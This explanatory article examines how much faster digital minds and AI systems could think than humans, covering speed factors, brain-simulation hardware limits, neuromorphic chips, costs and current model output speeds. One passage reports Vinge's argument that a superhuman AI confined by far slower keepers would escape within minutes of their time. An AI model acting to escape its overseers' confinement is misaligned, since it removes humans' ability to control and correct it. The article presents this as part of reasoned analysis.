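# Speed differences between digital minds and biological humans

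## What does it mean for a digital mind to run a thousand times faster than a person?

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software on a computer. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes the minds of biological creatures as a small corner of a much larger space of possible minds. Writers have worked out emulations in the most detail. An emulation is a digital mind that simulates the structure and activity of one particular human brain closely enough to think and behave as that person would. The economist Robin Hanson calls it an "em" in *The Age of Em* (2016). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses the broader term "digital person" for a digital mind enough like a human to count as a person, with emulations as the main example (Cold Takes, *Digital People FAQ*).

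Several writers have suggested that a digital mind could run thousands of times faster than a human one. They have tried to work out how this would affect the people who stayed as they were, including their wages, savings, votes, and ability to keep track of what the fast minds were doing.

### Why software has no natural pace

A person thinks at a roughly fixed rate because neurons need time to fire and recover, and signals need time to travel along nerve fibres. Nobody knows how to make the whole system run ten times faster.

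An emulation has no such built-in rate. The computer stores a very long list of numbers that describe the state of the simulated brain, and a rule for calculating what those numbers will be a moment later. If each application of the rule simulates a tenth of a millisecond of brain activity, ten thousand applications make up one second of thought. The resulting numbers are the same whether the computer takes an hour or a thousandth of a second to calculate them. An operator can pause the mind by keeping the numbers in memory and computing no further steps, or copy it by writing the same numbers to a second machine. Copying produces two minds that have the same memories up to that moment but live separately from then on.

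AI systems that aren't based on brain scans share these properties. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an AI's code describes it completely, so the same AI can run on any computer with enough power. An operator can speed it up, slow it down, pause it for any length of time, or copy it along with everything it has learned.

The outside world appears to move a thousand times more slowly to an uploaded mind that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and watches through a camera. *Sentience and clock speed* (Tomasik, 2011) quotes a passage by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky that makes this point.

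### Subjective time and the speed factor

Comparing fast and slow minds takes two measures of time. Wall-clock time is time as clocks and calendars in the physical world measure it. Subjective time is the amount of thinking and experience a mind gets through, measured by how long a biological human (someone thinking with an ordinary brain at ordinary speed) would need for it. The speed factor is the ratio between them:

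speed factor = subjective time ÷ wall-clock time

A mind with a speed factor of 1,000 is called a "1,000× mind". Converting between its time and a person's is simple arithmetic, but the results are hard to remember.

| | 10× mind | 1,000× mind | 1,000,000× mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time for one subjective day | 2.4 hours | 86 seconds | 0.09 seconds |
| Wall-clock time for one subjective year | 37 days | 8.8 hours | 32 seconds |
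| Subjective time in one wall-clock second | 10 seconds | almost 17 minutes | 11.6 days |
| Subjective time in one wall-clock day | 10 days | 2.7 years | 2,700 years |
| Subjective time in one calendar month | 10 months | 83 years | 83,000 years |
| Subjective time in one calendar year | 10 years | 1,000 years | 1 million years |

These figures assume a mind that runs around the clock. People don't work nonstop, so the gap in work done could be even wider. Forty years of full-time employment come to roughly 80,000 hours, which a 1,000× mind running continuously would get through in 80 hours, or just over three days.

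An emulation's speed factor is easy to measure because the simulation records how much brain time has passed. An AI that wasn't copied from a brain has no such record, so its speed can only be measured against how long a person would take to do the same work, and the result varies greatly from task to task. Genewein and colleagues note that current language models can take in several books in seconds, but we can infer little from this about how fast they would run a company.

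Whether a fast mind would *feel* its thousand years as a thousand years is a separate, unsettled question, and the answer matters little here. Karnofsky thinks that accurate enough simulations of people would be conscious, but adds on Cold Takes that they could be enormously productive even if they weren't.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has the best-known descriptions of life at these speeds, which the blogger Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*. An emulation at 10,000× would read a book in seconds and finish a doctoral thesis between lunch and dinner. At 1,000,000× it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are about right, since five hours at 10,000× are nearly six subjective years and eight hours at 1,000,000× are a little over 900. In another example, a friend of the 10,000× mind drops a teacup, and the mind watches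 it fall towards the carpet for several hours, with time to order a new cup, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Several hours is too long for a one-metre fall, which takes about 0.45 seconds, or an hour and a quarter at 10,000×.

### Speed, copies and quality

People who talk about "faster" minds often conflate three advantages: serial speed, which is the rate at which a single train of thought runs; the number of copies that can run side by side; and quality of thought, which means having ideas that a human would not reach at any speed. Bostrom names a type of superintelligence for each, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance,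 across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

One 1,000× mind and a thousand 1× copies get through the same amount of subjective time in a year. They would finish checking a thousand unrelated contracts at the same time. But if a mathematical problem would take one person ten years, with each step depending on the last, the fast mind would solve it in under four days. The thousand copies may need most of the ten years, because they can't start step fifty until one of them has finished step forty-nine. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. Someone running at 10× will find it ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching in parallel will find it only a bit sooner than one.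 The guide tentatively concludes that a speed superintelligence can do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well. The obvious exception is that groups bring together people who know different things, though a single fast mind could also try different approaches one after another.

Groups lose time to communication as well. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985) conjectured that a machine with *n* times the processing capacity would do much more than *n* times the science. Two scientists can share only a limited part of their thinking through speech, while the parts of one large machine could access each other in full detail. Solomonoff offered no measurement for this, and his claim is about large, well-connected minds, which extra hardware might make possible in addition to faster ones.

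Copying has its own advantages, and running a mind very fast depends on it more than it first appears. Once an emulation has learned a job, its copies already know how to do it. Copying also helps with ageing. Hanson expects emulated brains to grow inflexible with experience, so that after a few subjective centuries an emulation can no longer compete with younger ones and has to retire. At 1,000×, three subjective centuries pass in less than four months, so an employer who wanted a 1,000× engineer for a whole calendar year would have to keep restarting from a younger saved copy.

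Speed alone may do nothing to improve the quality of a mind's thinking. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) called a sped-up human-equivalent mind "weak superhumanity" and used "strong superhumanity" for something more than that. To illustrate the difference, Vinge imagined a dog's mind sped up enormously and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" The expected answer is no, although Vinge allowed that it might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind *before* speeding it up. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) notes that humans are no faster than dogs but are more intelligent, even if nobody can pinpoint exactly why.

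The example of a sped-up dog mind supports only the claim that speed multiplies the abilities a mind already has, including the ability to learn, and doesn't by itself supply missing ones. Unlike a dog, a person can write down what they worked out last year and teach themselves algebra, so a thousand years of one capable person's research might well add up to a great deal.

Hutter distinguishes a "speed explosion", a rapid increase in computing resources, from an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in intelligence far beyond the human level, and says that one need not bring the other. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe games, for example, a player could easily learn a perfect strategy, and extra speed would not improve its play after that. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also treats the two explosions as logically independent, and stipulates that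 extra speed with no other relevant change does not count as extra intelligence.

In practice, speed and quality of thought are hard to separate. A perfect strategy exists for chess, but no computer could carry it out. A program that searches further ahead in the same time plays better moves, so in a timed game extra speed improves the quality of play. Hutter accepts this, provided the algorithm uses the additional computation well. He adds that a mind that speeds up while its surroundings do not has more time to reflect on each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it gets fewer new facts per hour of thought. There may be a limit to how much a mind can work out from limited information.

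### Where the idea came from

The early versions were about AI, and the first was mostly about numbers of minds. Solomonoff assumed a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in science, computing costs that halved every four years or so, and about ten years to build ten thousand duplicates, enough to match the world's computer scientists. Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the argument for a speed explosion, in which faster machines design still faster ones, but Solomonoff's equations include only the size of the research community and the price of computing, not the speed of any one mind.

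Vinge discussed the speed of a single mind when arguing against trying to confine a superhuman AI. He compared the AI to a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times slower. Vinge argued that the prisoner would surely find a way out within a few years of the prisoner's own time, which would be minutes for the masters. He assumed that hardware would keep improving steadily and would lead to greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030. But he thought fast human-like minds were a poor guide to what would follow, and recommended thinking about the strong kind of superhuman AI instead.

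Since Bostrom in 2014, the standard illustration has been a brain emulation running on fast hardware. His teacup passage takes both the emulation and the hardware as given. Hanson then described a whole society of emulations, or "ems", and was unusually open about his assumptions. He assumes that brains can be emulated cheaply, and that the emulations can be copied and run at different speeds, typically 1,000 times human speed. He also assumes that brains remain so poorly understood that nobody can usefully redesign them beyond a few tweaks, so ems stay recognisably human. Finally, he assumes that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human level when ems arrive. This last assumption now looks wrong, because Genewein and colleagues describe current AI models as already superhuman in many respects, though not yet general enough, while human emulations remain hypothetical.

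Karnofsky makes weaker claims in a 2021 account on Cold Takes. Digital people "certainly aren't possible today", Karnofsky says, but there is no known reason why they should be impossible, and advanced AI might speed up science enough to produce them within decades. They need not be derived from human brains. Most of the argument applies to any digital entity with moral value and at least human-level skill.

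### What the thousandfold scenario needs

A thousandfold speed difference matters only if someone can build such minds and afford to run them that fast, and if the minds can act in the world.

The usual argument that digital minds can be built is Chalmers's emulation argument: the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and the emulation would be an AI. Critics have disputed each step. J. R. Lucas argued that humans are more sophisticated than any machine. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine can emulate human thought, and John Searle and Ned Block argued that even a successful emulation might not have a mind. Chalmers replies that Searle and Block's objection doesn't affect how the system would behave, and its behaviour is what would transform the rest of the world. Dreyfus and Penrose both allow that the brain may be some sort of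 physical mechanism, so engineers could build an artificial system that uses the same mechanism.

That reply may be enough to show that artificial intelligence is possible, but not that it could be fast. If thought depends on some special physical process that ordinary computers can't reproduce, that process might have a fixed speed, and there'd be no guarantee that anyone could copy its state. The thousandfold scenario needs the stronger assumption, which Hutter states, that a computer can calculate everything a human mind does. The scenario doesn't require emulation, since an AI of another design would also work if it could do most of what people do.

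Hanson assumes that the hardware cost of a brain emulation, or em, is roughly proportional to its speed, probably across a range from at least a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. A 1,000× em would then cost a thousand times as much per calendar hour but about the same per subjective hour, so an employer could get the same work done a thousand times sooner for about the same total cost. If cost rises faster than speed, employers would rent very fast minds only for emergencies.

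Acting in the world looks easier, at least for office work. Karnofsky, on Cold Takes, imagines digital people at virtual desks who send emails, write memos and join video calls, and others who steer robot bodies fitted with cameras and microphones. But the people and objects they deal with still move at ordinary speed. A 1,000× mind that orders a one-week laboratory experiment waits nineteen subjective years for the result, unless it slows down or pauses.

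## How fast could a simulated brain run?

People who expect a very large speed factor usually start by comparing the speeds of neurons and electronic parts. A neuron fires up to about 200 times a second, while the transistors in a computer chip switch on and off billions of times a second, about ten million times faster. A nerve fibre carries signals at up to about 120 metres a second, while signals between chips travel at close to the speed of light (300 million metres a second), about 2.5 million times faster.

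*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), estimates thinking speed from switching speed. Transistors are about ten million times faster than neurons, so even if a computer needed a thousand transistor operations, one after another, to do the work of a single neural spike, it would think 10,000 times faster than a person.

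Only operations that must happen in sequence count here, because a computer can do the others in parallel without taking any longer. A thousand sequential operations is a generous allowance for passing on a spike, enough for a pulse whose strength changes 999 times along the nerve, with each change depending on the one before. It doesn't cover the calculation that determines whether a neuron fires. Nobody knows the shortest chain of operations that could do that, although the guess on the page is that it isn't much longer than a thousand. The argument is about how fast "the abstract work of human-style thinking" could go in principle, and is explicitly not a prediction about simulating neurons in biological detail.

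### Fast chips, slow simulations

A simulation of a brain-sized network can run slower than a brain even when its chips run far faster than neurons. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024) describes a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. It ran on 14,012 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Each GPU's clock ticked 1.1 billion times a second, about ten million times faster than a neuron fires. One second of brain activity took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired 7 times a second on average, and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times. The speed factor was therefore between 1/65 and 1/119, roughly a billion times lower than the ratio of GPU speed to neuron speed.

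Most of the discrepancy arises because each GPU had to work through about six million neurons, whereas all 86 billion neurons in a brain work at once, each with its own machinery. Every update also takes many operations, and the results have to reach other chips. *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024), a commentary on the experiment, explains that communication between neurons quickly becomes more demanding than updating them.

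Hardware trends have made this worse. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) calculate that peak processing power has grown about threefold every two years, while the rate at which chips can read memory has grown 1.6-fold and the rate at which they can exchange data has grown 1.4-fold. A simulated brain depends heavily on both of these rates, because each spike requires the computer to access thousands of scattered places in memory.

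The network that Lu and colleagues ran was also much simpler than a brain. They started from MRI scans of one member of the team, which show roughly how much grey matter each small block of the brain contains and how strongly the blocks connect. The scans don't show which neuron connects to which, so the team filled in the individual connections by sampling. Each neuron was a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, with a single voltage that rises with incoming signals, drains away over time, and triggers a spike when it crosses a threshold. Neurons in the cortex had about 1,000 incoming synapses and those in the cerebellum 100, although a human neuron can have up to 10,000. Signals travelled along nerve fibres without delay, and the network could not learn.

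The model reproduced some features of the scanned brain. After the team fed it activity from the person's visual cortex, its response predicted how pleasant that person found a set of pictures, with a correlation of 0.575. This is evidence that computers can handle networks of this size, but only weak evidence about how much more computing power a thinking brain would need. Wang and Aimone note that the experiment included about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the computing power of an exascale computer, which does a billion billion operations a second. Today's largest machines therefore have roughly the computing power to simulate every synapse, but simulating learning and realistic branching neurons could require far more.

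The largest such simulation in 2026 doubled the number of synapses, to 100 trillion. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulation, which had 86 billion neurons and ran on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The paper reports how well the program scales, but not how fast it runs relative to real time. The processors did 24 million billion operations a second, about 1% of their theoretical peak.

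Feng and colleagues saved memory by regenerating synapses from a random seed whenever the program needs them, instead of storing them. In a test on part of the brain, this method and a more compact index together cut memory use to about a fifth. But regeneration works only because the connections are random and never change. An emulation of a particular person would have to store that person's actual connections and update them as the person learned.

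### Buying speed with more hardware

If a simulated brain is slow mainly because many neurons share each chip, it can be sped up by putting fewer neurons on each chip. Hanson relies on this when he claims that an emulation's cost rises in proportion to its speed, from about a millionth to a million times human speed. Suppose one chip handles six million neurons. Ten chips could handle 600,000 each and finish the same work in a tenth of the time. The operator rents ten times as much hardware for a tenth as long, so a subjective hour costs the same.

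Simulating a brain is unusually well suited to parallel computing. Many programs can't be sped up this way because each step needs the result of the last. But neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, so anything a person does within one second involves at most a few hundred spikes in sequence, no matter how many neurons take part. Hanson therefore expects emulations to run on highly parallel, specialised hardware and to change speed by moving to different hardware.

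Feng and colleagues' measurements support this over a modest range. Their whole-brain simulation ran almost 3.8 times faster on 18,432 computers than on 4,608, which is 94% of the ideal fourfold speed-up. The half-brain version scaled less well to the same number of computers. That was eight times its smallest number, but it ran only about 5.7 times faster, or 71% of the ideal, because the computers had too little calculation left to fill the time that messages took. These speed-ups are far below a factor of a million, and the losses were already growing.

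Cost may also stop being proportional to speed when an emulation runs very slowly. A computer has to store the brain's whole state at any speed, and at present memory largely determines how many chips an emulation needs, so running at half speed on the same chips saves nothing. To make a very slow emulation cheap, an operator would have to keep most of its state in cheaper, slower storage and fetch each part when it was needed.

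Faster emulations would also use more electricity, and Hanson relies on reversible chips, which ordinary computers don't use, to address this. A normal chip constantly erases information, and each erasure releases heat. A reversible chip keeps enough information to run its steps backwards. If it also changes its voltages gradually, it can recover most of the energy it uses. The energy it loses per operation is inversely proportional to the time the operation takes, so an operation that takes twice as long wastes half as much.

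If an operation takes time *t*, its cost is then

cost per operation = *a* × *t* + *b* ÷ *t*

where *a* is the rent for the device per unit of time and *b* reflects the price of energy and cooling. Slower devices waste less energy but need renting for longer. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which is why Hanson expects emulations to spend about as much on hardware as on energy and cooling. He calculates that they would use much less energy than a human brain does at the same speed.

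An emulation that wanted to be permanently ten times faster would rent ten times as many of these slow devices, so its energy bill per subjective hour would stay the same. An emulation that needed to speed up temporarily could run its existing devices faster. At twice the normal speed, the hardware cost per operation halves and the energy cost doubles, which raises the total by 25%. At ten times the normal speed, each operation costs about five times as much.

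Reversible hardware must periodically run its calculations backwards to clear its memory, so two emulations that have exchanged messages must coordinate to reverse those messages too. Slow devices also make every chain of sequential steps take longer, which limits how much the fastest emulations could use them. Reversible chips are necessary for the low energy bill but not for the basic argument for proportional cost.

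### How much time each step leaves

Extra hardware shortens the time each chip needs for its share of the work, but not the time a message takes to cross the machine.

A conventional simulation moves the brain forward in small steps, typically 0.1 milliseconds of brain time each, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. In each step, every chip updates its neurons, sends out any spikes, and waits for the others to finish. An emulation with a speed factor of *N* has to complete each step in 100/*N* microseconds (millionths of a second).

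| Speed factor | Time for each step | Distance light travels in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100 microseconds | 30 km |
| 5× | 20 microseconds | 6 km |
| 10× | 10 microseconds | 3 km |
| 100× | 1 microsecond | 300 m |
| 1,000× | 0.1 microseconds | 30 m |
| 1,000,000× | 0.0001 microseconds | 3 cm |

A rough estimate from 2026 used this approach and put early emulations at only about 5×. It starts from the computer memory needed to emulate a human brain, which the web summary of the emulation survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, puts at about 1 to 3 petabytes (1 to 3 million gigabytes). An H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so 20,000 of them would hold 1.6 petabytes.

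Each chip then simulates 4.3 million neurons. If a moderately detailed neuron takes about 345 operations per step, the chip has to do about 1.5 billion operations per step, which takes about 11 microseconds at 130 trillion operations a second. A 5× emulation has 20 microseconds for each step, which leaves about 9 for processing synapses and exchanging messages. A 10× emulation has only 10 microseconds, which is too little time to update the neurons.

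Even 5× human speed requires efficient software. Updating every synapse at every step would take about 10 exaflops (10 billion billion operations a second) at human speed. The 20,000 chips can do 2.6 exaflops in total, so the emulation would run at about a quarter of human speed. The 5× estimate is for an event-driven program, which updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect event-driven methods to cut the computing requirement by orders of magnitude, but they warn that most simulation software doesn't yet support these methods and that the gains shrink when many neurons are firing.

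The 2024 simulation's performance is another reason for caution. Lu and colleagues used one-millisecond steps, each of which took at least 65 milliseconds to compute. A 5× emulation would have to finish each step in 20 microseconds, more than 3,000 times faster, with more complicated neurons. Newer chips account for some of that gap, but software would have to close much of it. For a machine of that size, 5× is better treated as an upper limit than as a prediction.

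Emulations in general could run faster, because the 11 microseconds depend on how many chips the operator rents. With 200,000 chips instead of 20,000, updating the neurons would take about 1.1 microseconds, as Hanson's argument implies. Message delays set a harder limit. On LineShine, a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make one hop between computers, which is longer than a step at 100×. At 1,000×, light could travel only 30 metres during a step, too little to cross a large computer hall and return.

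### Do all the parts have to keep in step?

These limits on messages assume that every chip must receive data from every other chip before the next step can begin. Real brains don't work that way, because a spike takes time to travel along a nerve fibre, often several milliseconds, and has no effect on the neuron at the other end until it arrives.

If a spike takes 5 milliseconds to travel from one neuron to another and the simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the chip simulating the second neuron doesn't need to receive the spike until 50 steps later. It can keep calculating in the meantime, and the result will be the same as if the message had arrived immediately. The time available to deliver a message is therefore the delay along the fibre divided by the speed factor, and it can be much longer than a single step.

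Feng and colleagues built their program around this. In their simulation, delays ranged from one to 354 steps and averaged 75.7. The program sends urgent spikes first and uses spare network capacity to send the others early. The new method improved overall performance by 59% to 262% compared with standard communication methods, which make every computer receive and sort through many irrelevant messages.

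An average delay of 75.7 steps, at 0.1 milliseconds a step, is about 7.6 milliseconds. A 1,000× emulation would therefore have 7.6 microseconds to deliver a typical message, enough for seven hops on LineShine's network. Delays within a small patch of cortex are shorter. *Characterization and Compensation of Network-Level Anomalies in Mixed-Signal Neuromorphic Modeling Platforms* (Petrovici et al., 2014) studies a model of such a patch with an average delay of about 1.5 milliseconds. A 1,000× emulation of that model would have 1.5 microseconds per typical message, enough for barely more than one hop.

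Connections with a delay of only one step still have to meet the original deadline. Feng and colleagues drew their delays from statistical distributions, but in a real brain the shortest delays occur mostly in the shortest fibres. A designer could put neighbouring neurons on the same chip, where messages travel only millimetres, and use the network for long-distance messages.

Light travels about 2.5 million times faster than the fastest nerve signals, so a machine with the size and layout of a brain could in principle run at up to 2.5 million times human speed before signal delays held it back. This limit falls in proportion as the machine gets wider. If a brain is 15 centimetres across and the machine is 100 metres across, the limit is a little under 4,000 times human speed. Most nerve fibres are slower than the fastest ones, which raises the limit somewhat, but every switch between chips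 adds delay. The speed of light therefore seems to allow a thousandfold speed-up in a building-sized machine, while a millionfold speed-up would need hardware about as compact as a brain.

Each step also contains a chain of instructions that must run one after another. At 1,000×, a chip that ticks two billion times a second gets 200 ticks per step, which may be enough for a simple neuron. At 1,000,000×, each step lasts less than one tick, so no ordinary chip that calculates in steps of 0.1 milliseconds can reach the top of Hanson's range.

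Digital systems are still far from either limit. *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware* (Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues, 2024) cites neuroAIx, a specialised digital system that ran a standard model of a small piece of cortex at 20 times real time. The model has about 80,000 neurons, roughly a millionth as many as a human brain. According to the paper, sequential instructions limit the speed of small networks, and communication limits the speed of large ones.

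### Chips that behave like neurons

Schmidt and colleagues' own machine, BrainScaleS-1, does not run in steps. Developed at Heidelberg University, it contains analog circuits whose voltages follow the same kind of equations as the voltage across a neuron's membrane. The circuits move into their next state without having to calculate it, so the speed depends on how quickly they charge and discharge. BrainScaleS-1 typically runs at 10,000 times biological speed. *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (2019) explains that in its successor, BrainScaleS-2, the electrical properties of the chip make these changes about 1,000 times faster than in biology.

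Every neuron and synapse has its own circuit, so the network keeps the speed of its components as it grows, as long as it fits on the hardware. Schmidt and colleagues ran the model of a small piece of cortex on a silicon wafer 20 centimetres across and simulated more than a year of biological time in 53 minutes.

However, the team had to shrink the model from 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses to 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses to fit it on the hardware. The hardware couldn't form some of the remaining connections, so the team adjusted the others to compensate. The network didn't learn, although the chips can support learning, and users can't set the signal delays. Setup also takes time. Changing the settings and simulating ten seconds of biological time takes about ten seconds in total, so an experiment that short runs no faster than real time.

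BrainScaleS-2 is more flexible because its built-in processors can adjust synapses as a network runs, which allows learning. But the single chip described in *A scalable approach to modeling on accelerated neuromorphic hardware* (Müller, Arnold and colleagues, 2022) has only 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses, and Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2024 that a larger version was still in development.

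| System | Neurons | Synapses | Speed factor | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU simulation (Lu and colleagues) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 1/65 to 1/119 | Learning, signal delays, a real person's connections, most synapses |
| CerebroSim (Feng and colleagues) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Not reported | Learning, a real person's connections |
| BrainScaleS-1 (Schmidt and colleagues) | 7,712 | 2.4 million | 10,000 | Learning, adjustable delays, most of the original network |
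| BrainScaleS-2 (Müller and colleagues) | 512 | 131,072 | 1,000 | Everything beyond a very small network |

A full BrainScaleS-1 wafer has circuits for about 43 million synapses, so 100 trillion synapses would need at least 2.3 million wafers. *The Operating System of the Neuromorphic BrainScaleS-1 System* (2020) gives the size of one wafer module as 50 × 50 × 15 centimetres. Packed without gaps, 2.3 million modules would make a cube about 44 metres across. Light would cross it in 0.15 microseconds. At 10,000× speed, that is 1.5 milliseconds of simulated time, about as long as the fastest nerve signals take to cross a real brain. At Schmidt and colleagues' worst-case figure of 2 kilowatts per system, the cube would use nearly 5 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. The number of wafers needed would probably be much higher, since the cortex experiment used only about a twentieth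 of the available synapses. But the manufacturing process dates from 1999, and modern circuits are far smaller.

An emulation on analog hardware would also lose some of the advantages of being software. Müller and colleagues explain that nobody can interrupt the activity on the chip or repeat it exactly. Manufacturing differences also make two chips with the same settings behave slightly differently. The emulation might run at 10,000 times biological speed, but its operator couldn't pause it or copy it perfectly, as the operator of a digital emulation could.

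### What an emulation would cost, and how far off it is

The 20,000-chip emulation would cost $40,000 per calendar hour if each chip rented for about $2 an hour. If it reached 5×, that would be $8,000 per subjective hour, about forty times the cost of a professional who charges $200. If costs rose in proportion to speed, a 1,000× version would need four million chips and cost $8 million per calendar hour, or about $70 billion a year, but still $8,000 per subjective hour. Hanson's economy would be possible only if the price of a subjective hour fell below a human wage, because until then employers would have no reason to pay for a thousandfold speed-up.

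These prices depend on how much biological detail an emulation needs, which nobody knows. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom whose estimates for a human brain range from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> operations a second. At the low end, a handful of today's chips could run a person in real time, and running them 1,000 times faster would take only thousands of chips. At the high end, matching one person's speed would take a trillion exascale computers. A digital mind that did the same thinking without simulating neurons would avoid both this problem and the 0.1-millisecond step.

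Zanichelli and colleagues think computers may be able to emulate a human brain in real time "in the not-too-distant future". Getting the necessary data is much harder. The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole. At current speeds, mapping an entire human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes. A map also wouldn't show how strongly each neuron responds to its inputs, and Zanichelli and colleagues believe it will never be possible to record every neuron in a living human brain. Researchers would have to infer the missing information from the brain's structure and chemistry, and from experiments on smaller animals.

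Simulation of the fruit fly brain is much further along. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes a March 2026 demonstration by the San Francisco company Eon Systems, in which a simulation of a fly's 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses controlled a virtual body that walked and groomed itself. The simulated fly can't form memories, because its synapses never change. Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates for the human brain also leave out long-term learning. This is a serious omission for a fast emulation, because a mind that can't remember what it worked out an hour ago gains very little from extra time to think.

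## How much faster than people do today's AI systems work?

Nobody can yet emulate a human at any speed, so the nearest existing examples of fast digital thinking are AI models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They are an imperfect guide because they learn from text and aren't copies of anyone's brain. A model's speed factor for a task is the time a person would take divided by the time the model takes, whether or not the model experiences time.

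An AI model's speed relative to people varies greatly by task. It can write hundreds of times faster than a person types, respond more slowly than a person in conversation, and fail completely at a job a person would finish in a day.

### Writing speed

Language models read and write in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. An English token averages about three-quarters of a word. Most models write one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so tokens per second measures serial speed.

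A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces 6,000 tokens a minute, or about 4,500 words. Brysbaert (2024) combined 190 studies of reading in *How many words do we read per minute?* and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. The model therefore writes about 19 times as fast as the average adult reads.

The strongest models are slower than this. At their highest effort settings, GPT-6 Astra writes 54 tokens a second and Claude Opus 5 writes 52, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5*. The fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* in July 2026 was Mercury 2, at 939 tokens a second. Specialised chips can increase speed further. AI := Driven's *AI Model Comparison* (2026) lists GLM 4.7 at 538 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware and Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 on a Taalas chip.

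| Model | Tokens a second | Words a minute | Multiple of reading speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 52 | 2,340 | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54 | 2,430 | 10 |
| GLM 4.7 on Cerebras | 538 | 24,200 | 102 |
| Mercury 2 | 939 | 42,300 | 178 |
| Llama 3.1 8B on Taalas | 17,000 | 765,000 | 3,200 |

At 17,000 tokens a second, a model could write a 90,000-word book in seven seconds. But Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and the Taalas version also heavily rounds its stored numbers, so it can't do the work of GPT-6 Astra.

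Typing is closer to what the models do. An advanced typist copies about 120 words a minute, so GPT-6 Astra writes about 20 times faster. This understates the model's advantage, because the typist is copying a finished text while the model is composing a new one.

In live conversation, models react more slowly than people do, so the speed factor is below 1. Ganglani (2026), in *Streaming TTFT Benchmark*, measured a delay of 290 milliseconds before Gemini 4 Argon's first token appeared, which would allow a little over three reactions a second. *Ultra Instinct*, an essay by a researcher at the robot maker 1X, estimates that chat models react once or twice a second, while people in conversation adjust to each other five to ten times a second. Models that reason before they answer take even longer to respond.

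### Why tokens are a poor measure of thought

Current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and some need far more of it than others. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 got the same score on its Intelligence Index, a collection of difficult tests, but Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable used 78,000. If both wrote at the same speed, Astra would finish in about a third of the time.

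The same model can also take very different amounts of time depending on its effort setting. At maximum effort, Astra takes 19.2 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis' index and scores 57. One setting lower, it takes 9.4 minutes and scores 55. It writes at almost the same speed at both settings, 45 and 47 tokens a second.

People write down much less of their thinking than models do. Astra's 27,000 tokens are about 20,000 words, which would take an advanced typist nearly three hours to type, but a person solving the same problem might write only half a page of notes. A model that writes 20 times faster than a person but needs 40 times as many words is slower at the task.

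### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, tried to measure human speed in a way that applies to any activity. They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

The method is to count the different actions a person could have taken in a given time, ignoring variations that don't affect the task. A typist at 120 words a minute strikes about 10 keys a second. English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits a second. Typists rely on that predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters.

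People are also slow at taking in information, so slow finger movements don't explain the result. In blindfolded speedcubing, the player studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. Specifying one of the cube's possible arrangements takes about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which comes to 11.8 bits a second. A champion who memorised the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds took in nearly 18 bits a second.

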